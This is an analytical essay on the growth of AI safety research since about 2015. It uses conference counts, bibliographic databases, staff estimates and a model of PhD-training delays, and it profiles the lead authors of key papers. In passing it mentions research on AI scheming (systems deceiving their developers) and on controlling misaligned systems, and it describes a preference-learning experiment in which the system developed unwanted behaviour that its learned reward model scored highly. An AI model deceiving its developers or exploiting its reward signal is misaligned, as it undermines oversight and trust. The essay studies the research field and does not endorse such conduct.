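The early growth rates are unreliable because they rest on few papers. The number of safety papers nearly tripled in 2020, but that was an increase of only 17, and safety's share slipped the next year. The share rose every year from 2022 on. There were 370 safety papers in 2024, compared with 215 from 2019 to 2023 combined.

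*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted safety papers at these three conferences and seven others to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Of 69,290 papers, 2,182 were about safety: 34 in 2020, 126 in 2021 and 2022 combined, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of papers grew 2.7-fold from 2023 to 2024, the same as at the three conferences. The table's last row is incomplete, but safety papers at ICLR and ICML probably more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. The two conferences accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025, which would include about 430 on safety at Silva's average share for that year, and they accepted 999 safety papers in 2026.

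The two counts overlap, and both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Silva also ran a sample through a Google model, which agreed with the DeepSeek model in 98 per cent of cases on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. The models agreed less well on whether that concern was central to a paper or secondary, which makes the totals less certain than the trend. The ethics papers came from the same conferences and went through the same classifier, yet their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout. A classifier that favoured recent papers would probably have inflated the ethics share as well as the safety share.

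Conference papers appear months after the research is done. Researchers submit to ICLR the previous autumn, to ICML in about January and to NeurIPS in May, so they finished most of the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024. These conferences also reject 70 to 80 per cent of submissions, and a paper accepted on the second attempt is delayed by another six months or more. Much of the research behind the 2024 jump therefore dates from 2023.

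Nearly all the growth was in empirical work. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a system's score on a standard test. Agent foundations, the main kind of foundational work, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Silva describes this as almost disappearing, but its share fell because empirical work grew, while the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences went from about six to about eight.

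The topics of the experiments also changed. Interpretability and closely related work fell from 56 per cent of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to a third in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail) was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The two counts probably differ because Silva put robustness work on narrow image-recognition systems under reliability.

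In both counts, some of the topics closest to the field's original concerns remain small. Silva found only 28 papers in six years on scheming (AI systems that deceive their developers in pursuit of their own goals), tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and ways to control a system that may be misaligned. Much of the growth was therefore in work close to ordinary machine learning, which researchers could take up without changing their methods much.

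### Preprints and the years before 2020

Conference counts leave out workshop papers, company reports, forum posts and preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of twelve conferences, excluded preprints partly because authors often post a paper while a conference is still considering it, so the paper could be counted twice. That made sense for a study of who works with whom, but it is a drawback for dating a field's growth, because preprints appear before the conference versions.

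Searches in *A genealogy of AI safety* found about 34 preprints on mechanistic interpretability and related methods in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025. The number doubled in 2021 even though safety's share at the three conferences didn't rise that year. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. But many of the later ones may have had little to do with safety, because developers adopted the method as a standard way to train language models.

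Another database, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, holds close to 4,000 papers, which gives some idea of how many never appear at the conferences. Its compiler says that coverage of 2020 and 2021 is thin, so the database can't be used to date the growth of empirical research.

The main source for earlier years is *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020), which covers research on transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It includes about 360 papers and reports that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had produced since 2016. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical papers from these organisations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020, and they could not explain the fall.

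Technical papers with no link to a safety organisation rose from 19 to 32, though Riedel and Deibel had no systematic way of finding them. Including these papers makes the fall smaller, with the total dropping from 92 to 82. Including blog and forum posts turns the fall into a rise. The pandemic might have disrupted research, and some recent papers had probably not yet reached the lists Riedel and Deibel used. But either problem should also have affected papers on strategy and policy, and their number did not fall. The fall is even odder because Riedel and Deibel gave a preprint a new date once a journal or conference published it, which moves papers into the latest year.

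Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, extended the same collection and found that the number of preprints fell sharply after 2019. They suspected that recent papers were missing, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite, and ran it over the AI section of arXiv, the preprint server. With the papers it found included, preprints rose as fast as forum posts. The classifier was only moderately accurate, and it would have produced more false positives as the AI section grew. Still, missing papers are the most likely reason for most of the fall in 2020.

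Kirchner and colleagues report that the field grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of that rise came about because the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, opened in 2018. The largest of the study's five topic groups was foundational research, so the total is a poor measure of how much experimental work grew.

The TAI database has a flaw that matters more for the pipeline explanation than the puzzling fall does. Riedel and Deibel included only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI, and left out those that would probably have been written anyway. They also found papers mostly by asking safety organisations for lists. Commenting on their post, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that this probably works against junior PhD students in particular, and that two of them, Dan Hendrycks and the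 2018 fellow Aditi Raghunathan, would have ranked at or near the top for citations in most years if all their safety-relevant work had counted. Steinhardt had written papers with Raghunathan and admitted to being biased, but Steinhardt's example is hard to dismiss. The database included a Hendrycks paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted one from the same year that had four times the citations and no DeepMind co-authors.

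Riedel replied that papers like Hendrycks's would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that about half of the DeepMind papers in the database would fail the same test, and Riedel agreed that most of those should also be excluded. Selecting papers by motive therefore excludes many of the field's early experiments on neural networks, including heavily cited ones by doctoral students.

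### Staff and organisations

Growth can be measured by counting people instead of papers, though this still requires deciding who works on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety in 2025. Its graphs show slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and fast growth afterwards, and a curve fitted to the whole period rises by 21 per cent a year.

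The early part of that curve is unreliable. The author estimated each organisation's present staff from websites, LinkedIn and publications, and assigned that number to every year since its founding, so the curve cannot show when existing organisations expanded. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers from its first year, although AI Impacts found only three or four there at the end of 2016. The estimate for 2015 is about 50 people across the field. A commenter who was around then thought that at most 30 worked on the risks of advanced AI, and the author agreed that the estimate was too high. Correcting the error would lower the early figures and make the later growth steeper.

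Founding dates provide evidence of growth that does not depend on staff numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 69 technical organisations and research groups. Thirteen were founded before 2019, none in 2019, three in 2020 and 48 from 2021 to 2024. The list includes few groups that have closed, so it probably undercounts those founded in earlier years, but the undercount would have to be very large to explain the difference between the earlier and later years.

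The same author had estimated about 300 technical staff in 2022, so the number roughly doubled in three years. Safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold over the same period. Some of the difference could come from staff now submitting work to conferences instead of posting it on a forum, but many of the new papers must have come from people outside the listed organisations.

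### Why other counts start in 2015 or 2016

Surveys of the published literature find growth much earlier. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases by keyword and found a significant increase in research since 2015, with interpretability contributing most. But fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms each appear as keywords in more than 700 of the papers they found. Both techniques predate the rise of deep learning, and their prominence suggests that a good part of this literature is not about neural networks.

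*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the number published had grown since 2016. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a concern for anyone who uses machine learning. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before the steepest part of the rise had reached the conferences.

The most informative of the early dates comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and Acharya started from groups of papers that cite one another, which catches relevant work without the expected keywords. The groups on robustness contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew slowly from about 2015, then rapidly from around 2017. The largest contained 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial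 examples, which are inputs altered to fool a system. In a classic case, imperceptible changes to a photograph of a school bus led a neural network to label it an ostrich.

These experiments on deep learning began within a few years of its rise. If they count as AI safety, empirical work hardly came late, and there is little delay for a missing PhD pipeline to explain. Riedel and Deibel leave most of them out because the researchers who ran them were thinking about the weaknesses of existing systems. That choice makes sense if AI safety is defined by its aim. But under that definition, part of the delay was in people adopting the aim, since others were already doing similar experiments for other reasons.

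The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The yearly number quadrupled over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023. ETO's count includes work on robustness, explanation, bias and the testing of deployed systems. ETO built its classifier partly on rules of thumb for recognising safety papers, and it mentions year of publication as one of the clues, so the method itself could produce some of the measured growth.

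In ETO's later figures, which cover the broad field, articles with an American author grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365 per cent for China and 1,481 per cent for India. Over the same five years, the number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose 41-fold. A large literature on making AI reliable already existed in 2019, and the 41-fold rise was in a small part of it.

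Researchers who read the same abstracts can disagree about whether to call most of the papers "safety" research. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out safety papers, with a definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Silva found 1,882 of those papers in the newer collection, but Silva's classifier labelled only 27 per cent of them as safety, with 31 per cent labelled as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning.

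### The turning points that hold up

The best-supported turning point is 2023. The conference counts show their largest jump in 2024, which, allowing for publication delay, places much of the underlying research in 2023. Neither the growth of the conferences nor the choice of conferences explains this jump, and ethics papers at the same conferences show no similar increase. ETO, which used a far broader definition and a different collection of papers, also found an unusual jump in 2023.

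There is weaker evidence of an earlier upturn around 2021, when interpretability preprints doubled and people began founding new organisations at a faster rate. The doubling amounts to about 35 papers, too few to change the conference totals much even if all of them had been accepted. The founding dates are firmer evidence, but a new organisation needs time to hire people and publish. The 2021 upturn looks like the start of a build-up whose results reached the conferences in 2023 and 2024.

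The take-off in robustness research around 2017 also looks real, though whether it counts as AI safety depends on the definition. For experiments motivated by concern about advanced AI, growth is hardest to judge from 2016 to 2018, because the three-conference count starts in 2019 and the TAI database mixes experiments with foundational work. Such experiments existed by 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind published theirs on learning from human ratings, but how quickly they multiplied over the next two years is unknown.

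## Does that growth match the delay a PhD imposes?

The timing of the growth matches the delay a PhD imposes only if doctoral students publish nothing until they graduate, and even then the programmes of 2015–2018 were far too small to have caused the growth. If students publish during the degree, as most do, the programmes' output should have risen steadily from about 2019 and levelled off by 2025. Instead, safety papers at the main conferences stayed rare until 2022 and then increased rapidly.

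### A model of the delay

Testing this requires a prediction of how many papers the programmes should have produced each year. Economists use distributed-lag models for problems of this kind, where one cause has effects over several later years. Applied to safety papers, the model is:

P(t) = Σ [N(c) × s(c) × b(t − c)] + E(t)

P(t) is the number of safety papers in year t. N(c) is the number of students in the cohort that joined in year c, and s(c) is the share of them who work on safety. The lag distribution, b(t − c), is the average number of papers that each of those safety students publishes t − c years after joining. E(t) counts papers by everyone else, such as professors, company researchers and switchers. The Σ means that the expression in brackets is added up over every cohort up to year t.

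The Open Phil AI Fellowship is the easiest programme to test, because the size of every class is public. Assume that every fellow works on safety (s = 1) and publishes no safety papers at the main conferences in the year of the award, an average of 0.3 the year after, 0.7 the year after that, and one a year from then on, even after graduating. These lags are a guess, but they fit the estimate that students publish a first paper one to three years after they start. Most fellows were already partway through a PhD, so this amounts to assuming that they took up safety when they received the award.

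In 2022, for example, the seven fellows from 2018 were four years past their award, so they should have published 7 × 1 = 7 papers. The eight from 2019 were three years past theirs, which gives 8 × 1 = 8. The ten from 2020 add 10 × 0.7 = 7, the five from 2021 add 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the eleven new fellows add nothing. The total is 23.5. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 48 safety papers that year, which leaves 24.5 for everyone else.

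The table repeats the calculation for each year. The prediction for 2026 covers the full year, but the actual count leaves out NeurIPS.

| Year | Predicted papers by fellows | Actual safety papers | Fellows' share | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1 | 9 | 23% | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 7.3 | 26 | 28% | 18.7 |
| 2021 | 15.6 | 31 | 50% | 15.4 |
| 2022 | 23.5 | 48 | 49% | 24.5 |
| 2023 | 31.8 | 101 | 31% | 69.2 |
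| 2024 | 37.7 | 370 | 10% | 332.3 |
| 2025 | 41.0 | 744 | 6% | 703.0 |
| 2026 | 41.0 | 999 | 4% | 958.0 |

The shares for 2021 and 2022 are surprisingly large because the field was so small that a few dozen students could have written half of its conference papers. But the fellows' predicted output rises by only 19 per cent in 2024, when the actual count nearly quadrupled.

Even these predictions are probably too high, because not every fellow worked on safety. About two-thirds of the fellows' biographies describe safety work, if we generously count research on robustness and interpretability. Open Philanthropy's 2020 class included Dan Hendrycks, who was building tests of how well a model's behaviour matches human values, but also Cody Coleman, who was making machine learning cheaper. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Aidan Gomez as working on scaling neural networks towards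 trillions of parameters.

The papers' acknowledgements also suggest that the model overestimates how many safety papers the fellows wrote. The model's estimate is 200 between 2019 and 2026, but only 120 papers at the three conferences credit Open Philanthropy, and those include papers funded by its other grants. Some fellows will have stopped crediting it after their funding ended, and the search for acknowledgements missed a few. Still, the true number is unlikely to be much above 200.

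### The most the fellows could have written

If there were no lags, and all 41 fellows had published one safety paper every year from the start, their papers would have made up most of the 48 papers in 2022 and two-fifths of the 101 in 2023, but only a ninth of the 370 in 2024 and an eighteenth of the 744 in 2025.

This is close to an upper limit on what the fellowship could have contributed directly. To account for all of 2024, the fellows would have needed to average nine safety papers each, at conferences that reject most submissions. One person could reach nine by joining many large collaborations, but a group in which a third worked mainly on other subjects could not average that many. Any paper that two fellows wrote together would count only once, so the average would have to be even higher.

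An estimate of one paper per fellow was already too high in the early years. There were fifteen fellows by the summer of 2019, and the three conferences accepted nine safety papers that year. Even if fellows contributed to all nine, that was only 0.6 papers per fellow.

### Could a doctoral programme produce such a sharp rise?

A doctoral programme can't easily cause a sudden jump in papers, because each cohort's papers come out over several years. With the lags assumed here, a student's yearly output rises by 0.3 papers, then 0.4, then 0.3. The yearly increase in papers is therefore a weighted average of the three previous intakes, with weights of 30, 40 and 30 per cent.

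The conferences accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023. If new students had written all the extra papers, an average of about 269 students a year would have had to take up safety from 2021 to 2023. The fellowship took five students in 2021 and eleven in 2022.

Intake also could not have been steady at 269 a year, because the count rose by only 53 in 2023. Since 30 per cent of 177 is 53, at most about 177 students could have joined in 2022. At least 660 would then have had to join in 2023, nearly four times as many, to produce the jump in the count in 2024. This assumes that nobody joined in 2020 or 2021. If anyone did, intake would have had to rise even more sharply in 2023.

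The programmes with known numbers show nothing like this. CHAI's yearly intake was in single figures and seems to have fallen after 2020.

New doctoral enrolments did not jump in computer science as a whole either. According to CRA, they peaked at 1,714 in 2021 in the departments it tracked, then fell. The 660 safety students needed in 2023 would have been nearly two-fifths of that peak. The comparison is rough, because the conference authors come from all over the world and CRA covers only North America. CRA's survey also misses some departments. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts its average response rate at 73 per cent for American institutions. But neither problem is large enough to hide several hundred extra safety students in a single year.

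Applications rose 78 per cent, from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025, according to CRA, and almost all of the increase came from abroad. But departments did not expand to match, so the rise in applications does not imply a similar rise in theses.

The supply of PhDs changes slowly over longer periods, too. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that the number of computer science doctorates in North America grew by about 7 per cent a year between 2003 and 2014, a rate that doubles the number in roughly a decade, while the number of professors grew by 1.4 per cent a year. The number of people publishing computer science papers grew faster than either, at 10.6 per cent, because many of them were students, worked outside universities or lived on other continents.

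Students can change subject even when the total stays flat. If several hundred students already doing machine learning PhDs moved to safety in 2022 and 2023, the number of safety papers could have jumped without any change in admissions. That jump would be evidence of how easily people could switch, not of a wait for new people to train.

### What if students publish only after the degree?

Some people treat a PhD as a five- or six-year delay whose only output is a graduate. On that assumption, the programmes' start dates and the length of a PhD are enough to predict roughly when safety research would grow. Students who entered in autumn 2016, 2017 and 2018 and took the median 5.6 years had finished by mid-2022, mid-2023 and mid-2024. Safety papers doubled in 2023 and nearly quadrupled in 2024.

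They would have been wrong about the amount of growth. About forty people had taken part in the programmes by the end of 2018. Suppose that 13 of them started a PhD in each of those three autumns and that each published one paper a year from graduation on. These participants would have written 13 papers in 2022, 26 in 2023 and 39 in 2024, but the actual totals were 48, 101 and 370. The predicted output rises by 13 papers a year, while actual output rose by 53 in 2023 and 269 in 2024.

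For new graduates to account for that growth, 53 would have had to start publishing on safety in 2023, and 269 in 2024. The 269 would be about 15 per cent of the 1,790 computing doctorates that CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* recorded for 2024. Most of them would also have had to enter safety programmes in 2018, when hardly any existed. Russell and Dragan admitted at most ten students in 2017 and 2018 combined. Only one of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI fellows, Michael Janner, was about to start a PhD, and his stated interest in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* was in giving machines the flexible problem-solving of humans.

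Graduation dates are also so spread out that even a fivefold jump in admissions in 2018 would have increased the number of papers only gradually.

Computing doctorates did not surge in time to explain the jump in safety papers. CRA's *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024) reports that doctorates rose by 0.8 per cent in 2022–23 at departments that responded in both years. In 2025 they grew by 14.4 per cent, even though departments admitted 12.8 per cent fewer new students. CRA attributes this growth to the larger intakes of the early 2020s finishing their degrees. That fits the delay a PhD imposes, but the growth came a year after the jump in safety papers.

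The assumption behind this version is also false for most students. Larivière cites a large survey of doctoral students who had completed at least a year of their programme. Two-thirds of those in engineering had some research output, and 47 per cent had a journal article. This version of the delay therefore describes students less accurately than the others do, although it fits the dates best.

### Changing the assumptions

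Each row of the next table changes one or more of the model's assumptions. The numbers are predicted safety papers, except in the first row.

| Assumption | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 |
| 41 fellows, lags as above | 2 | 7 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| 41 fellows, no lag | 15 | 25 | 30 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
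| 41 fellows, three times as many papers each | 6 | 22 | 47 | 71 | 95 | 113 | 123 |
| 88 people from all the programmes | 28 | 39 | 53 | 65 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| 39 people, papers only after the degree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 39 |

The 88 people are the fellows, up to 25 Berkeley students whom CHAI could have recruited between 2017 and 2022, the two scholarship holders, and the twenty or so students on the Future of Life Institute's grants. Some people are counted twice, so the true number is lower. Including all of them makes the fit worse in the early years. The prediction for 2019 is 28 papers, but there were only nine, so many of these people must have been working on something else or publishing elsewhere. The prediction for 2024 is less than a quarter of that year's total.

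Tripling the fellows' productivity causes a similar problem. The prediction for 2023 is then close to the actual count, but the predictions for 2021 and 2022 are about 50% too high, and the prediction for 2024 is still less than a third of the actual count.

Nobody has counted the students outside these programmes. If they arrived on roughly the same timetable as the fellows, the original prediction of 38 papers for 2024 would have to grow almost tenfold to account for all 370. The same multiple would raise the prediction for 2021 from 16 papers to about 153, five times the actual 31. The prediction can at most double without exceeding 31 papers in 2021, which gives about 75 papers in 2024, or a fifth of the total. This limit is more useful than the one based on 41 fellows because it doesn't require knowing how many students there were.

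This assumes that each researcher's productivity stays the same. If researchers published far more safety papers in 2024 than researchers at the same career stage did in 2021, the early years would not set that limit. Something other than the number of trained people, such as better tools or more interest from the conferences, would then have to explain the growth.

Counting the people in university groups in 2025 gives a similar answer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes about 14 active groups with an estimated 125 people, including professors. If each person wrote one paper, they would have produced about 17 per cent of that year's safety papers. One commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, thought the analysis missed a lot of academics, and its estimate of ten people at CHAI does look low, since the centre reported 25 PhD students a few years earlier. But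 at the same rate, even 250 people would account for only about a third of the papers.

Fellows who become supervisors could have a larger effect, but most could not have had it by 2024. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* uses a measure called the academic reproductive number to compare the supply of new PhDs with the tenure-track jobs open to them. It puts a new PhD's chance of getting such a job at roughly 10 to 20 per cent in many engineering disciplines. At that rate, four to eight of 41 fellows would eventually become professors.

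Fellows probably do better than average, so suppose that all fifteen from 2018 and 2019 started their own groups in 2023 and took on two safety students a year. With the usual lags, those students would publish nine papers in 2024, 30 in 2025 and 60 in 2026. Those 60 papers would be 6 per cent of the 2026 total, which does not yet include NeurIPS.

CHAI's graduates had a head start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT dates from 2021, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it has ten people. If Dorsa Sadigh and Jaime Fernández Fisac had groups of the same size, and each member of the three groups published one safety paper in 2024, they would have produced 30 papers, or 8 per cent of the total.

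A fellow can also lead a team at a company or nonprofit, without waiting for a professorship or for students to apply. Ten fellows with ten people each could have produced about 100 papers in 2024. This is the most promising way to defend the pipeline explanation, because a few trained people could have had a large, sudden effect. But their hundred team members would already need to know how to run experiments, so the shortage would have been of experienced leaders, as in the supervisory version, rather than of people with technical skills.

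Early papers may also have brought in researchers who had no contact with the fellows. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a model in which scientists join a field after reading its papers. The number working on a subject next year equals this year's number, minus those who leave, plus a fixed number of recruits for each paper published this year. If safety spread like this, a few extra papers in 2020 could have led to many more by 2024, and all of those later papers would be counted in the model used here as the work of people other than the fellows. But a constant rate of recruitment doesn't explain why growth went from doubling to nearly quadrupling and back to doubling. Something else must have made the subject more attractive, or easier to enter, in about 2023.

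Under every assumption tested about the direct effect, therefore, new doctoral students from these programmes wrote at most a minority of the safety papers in 2024, most likely a small one. The estimates for the years before 2023 are much less certain. For 2021, they range from no papers to more than the conferences accepted, depending on the assumptions. The programmes may well have mattered a great deal in those earlier years, when one productive student could change the yearly total by several per cent.

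### How other shortages ended

Labour economists have long modelled shortages of scientists and engineers, and their models also start from the time it takes to train someone. The best known is in Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains it using the founding of NASA in 1958. When demand for engineers jumps, universities need about four years to train more, so salaries rise. The higher salaries attract students, who graduate into a glut. Salaries fall, fewer people enrol, and four years later there is another shortage. On a graph of salaries against numbers employed, the path looks like a cobweb.

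The model has fit enrolment data well. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, a thesis that extended Freeman's work, closely matched the number of students entering American engineering courses from 1948 to 1986, with research spending and starting salaries among the main influences.

The pattern depends on employers having few alternatives, however. Kuehn and Salzman attribute the cycles partly to the difficulty of finding substitutes for engineering skills. The National Academy of Engineering notes that temporary visas for skilled workers, which the United States expanded in 1990, let employers add engineers within about a year instead of waiting four years. This made the cycles shorter and the swings in pay smaller.

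Freeman's students look only at current salaries when they decide what to study. Ryoo and Rosen, whose work the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) describes, let them look ahead. Their model has four equations:

1. The salary of engineers depends on how many there are and on changes in demand.
2. The number of new entrants depends on the salaries they expect, the appeal of other professions and the number who entered a year earlier.
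3. The number of engineers this year is last year's number, minus those who left, plus new entrants.
4. Career prospects depend on expected future earnings, with distant earnings counting for less.

Ryoo and Rosen found that the supply of engineers responded strongly to demand, and that students seemed to look ahead. If they do, supply should swing less than Freeman's model suggests. Participants at the National Research Council's workshop doubted that the model would work as well for PhDs, because the lags are much longer and research grants can create demand for graduate students even when there are few jobs for them afterwards.

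The distributed-lag model used here takes the number of students as given, so it leaves out this response to demand. Including it would not help to explain 2024. If better job prospects in 2022 or 2023 drew people into doctoral programmes on AI safety, most of them would finish in 2028 or later, and most of their first papers would have appeared in 2024 or later.

The National Research Council's workshop report also describes how a shortage can end without new entrants. The shortage will probably be brief if doctoral students can easily move into a new research area when it emerges, but it may last much longer if they need a lot of retraining or don't know which fields are opening up. Postdocs are another reserve of trained people, and models that count only enrolments and degrees leave them out.

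American biomedical research went through something similar around 2000. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget roughly doubled, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that for every extra NIH-funded place, universities enrolled about one extra doctoral student that same year. But a biomedical PhD often takes six years or more, and the new graduates entered the job market just as the funding stopped growing. In the meantime, laboratories had filled most of their new postdoctoral positions with scientists who had trained abroad.

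AI safety had no comparable group of foreign specialists to draw on, because hardly anyone anywhere had trained in it. Researchers from other parts of machine learning could have filled the gap quickly. Computer science began in much the same way. Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (*A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, 2015) studied 1.3 million computer science authors and classed newcomers as immigrants if none of their co-authors in their first year had published in the field before. Immigrants made up 91 per cent of newcomers in 1960, when the field was new, and about 22 per cent in 2009.

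## Were the authors new PhDs or researchers who changed subject?

Most safety papers seem to come from people who trained in other subjects. Only two of the people who led eight well-known papers from 2017 to 2022 had begun a doctorate in a group that worked on AI safety. By 2026, about five in six safety papers at the main conferences had no visible link to a safety organisation or funder. If the missing pipeline was the obstacle, there should be few early papers, and later ones should come mainly from people trained in the new programmes. Early papers were indeed few, but later ones apparently did not come mainly from those people.

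### Eight papers and who led them

Five of the eight papers appeared between 2017 and 2019, when safety experiments on neural networks were still rare. The best known is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that Dewey pointed to that year. Jan Leike, one of its authors, explained the method to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. People compared short video clips of a simulated robot, and a neural network learned to predict which clip they would prefer. A standard learning algorithm then used those predictions to train the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify by hand but easy to recognise. If people stopped giving ratings partway through, the system sometimes developed odd behaviour that the network scored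 highly but nobody wanted.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced tiny game worlds that each test a learning system for one kind of unsafe behaviour, such as causing needless damage on the way to a goal. In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders and colleagues had a person block a system's disastrous moves in Atari games until a second system had learned to do the blocking. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave studied opponents that win by behaving in ways that look random. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the backflip experiment's method to text.

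The other three papers date from 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used similar training to make an assistant both helpful and harmless. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels that marked which statements were true.

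The table sorts the first-named authors by their training.

| Paper | Lead author | Training | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preferences, 2017 | Christiano | doctorate in theoretical computer science | PhD in another subject |
| Gridworlds, 2017 | Leike | doctorate in machine learning | PhD in machine learning |
| Trial without Error, 2017 | Saunders | master's degree in computer science | no PhD |
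| Adversarial Policies, 2019 | Gleave | doctoral student with Russell's centre at Berkeley | doctorate begun in a safety group |
| Fine-Tuning, 2019 | Ziegler | left a doctorate at Stanford | no PhD |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ouyang | doctorate in psychology | PhD in another subject |
| Helpful and harmless, 2022 | Bai | doctorate in physics | PhD in another subject |
| Latent Knowledge, 2022 | Burns | doctoral student at Berkeley, with Jacob Steinhardt among the supervisors | doctorate begun in a safety group |

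In total, three people had a PhD in another subject, two had no PhD, two came from safety groups and one had an earlier PhD in machine learning. One of the five early papers and one of the three later ones came from a safety group, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

Gleave and Burns, the two from safety groups, fit the pipeline explanation, though neither needed the long wait. Gleave published *Adversarial Policies* about two years into the PhD. Burns's supervisor, Steinhardt, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and so had taken up the subject before most of the remedies existed.

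Leike's case is more unusual than it appears in the table. Leike's doctorate, under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, was in machine learning, but Leike told Wiblin and Harris that it had focused on theory. Leike then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, expecting to continue with theory, before deciding that experiments were more valuable and moving to DeepMind to do them. This change of mind took months, and Leike did not retrain before the move.

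The sorting also involves some judgement. Hutter co-authored the 2018 review of safety literature with its first author, Tom Everitt, who was another of Hutter's students and a co-author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*. If Hutter's group counts as a safety group, Leike belongs in that category, which would then have three people, and the tally would include no ordinary machine-learning PhDs. Christiano is also hard to place. By November 2016 Christiano had already proposed studying how to align AI built with existing methods, so the interest in safety was there during the doctorate in theoretical computer science, but it had not come from any programme.

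Eight papers chosen because they are famous cannot represent a field. Five come from companies, which can hire people without doctorates more easily than universities can. The first author's background is weak evidence about the other nineteen people on a twenty-author paper. The papers are also not independent. Four are about training systems on human ratings, and some of the same people wrote them. Christiano and Leike also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, co-wrote the 2017 backflip paper, the 2019 paper on text and the Anthropic paper.

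That overlap is probably the best evidence in the tally for the pipeline argument. A handful of people who already knew which experiments to run used the same method on successive projects and taught it to colleagues from psychology and physics. If the field was short of anyone, it was short of people like them. But they taught inside companies, and their recruits led major papers without first going back to graduate school.

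### What one recruiter was looking for

When Leike gave that interview in March 2018, DeepMind's technical safety team was still small, and he described a shortage that at first sounds like the pipeline explanation. Leike said the field was most short of people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience, and that it lacked talent much more than funding. DeepMind would have hired more such people if it could have found them.

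But the candidates had to have the research background and be excited about working on safety. Leike thought anyone who could already do machine-learning research had all the skills safety research required, because the tools and the way of thinking were the same. He advised people to do an ordinary machine-learning PhD and switch to safety in its later years or afterwards. He thought some people moved to safety too early and neglected their skills, and that those who tried to become independent safety researchers at the start of their careers tended not to succeed.

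This supports half of the pipeline argument. Leike agreed that the skills take years to acquire and that most people acquire them during a doctorate. But the argument also assumes that students need supervisors who know about safety, which Leike did not say. Leike advised choosing a supervisor who was good at supervising and had plenty of time, and being wary of the very famous. Leike even thought the degree was replaceable, because what mattered was the skills that came with it. Google's residency programme could provide something similar, and some people left a PhD midway for an industrial lab.

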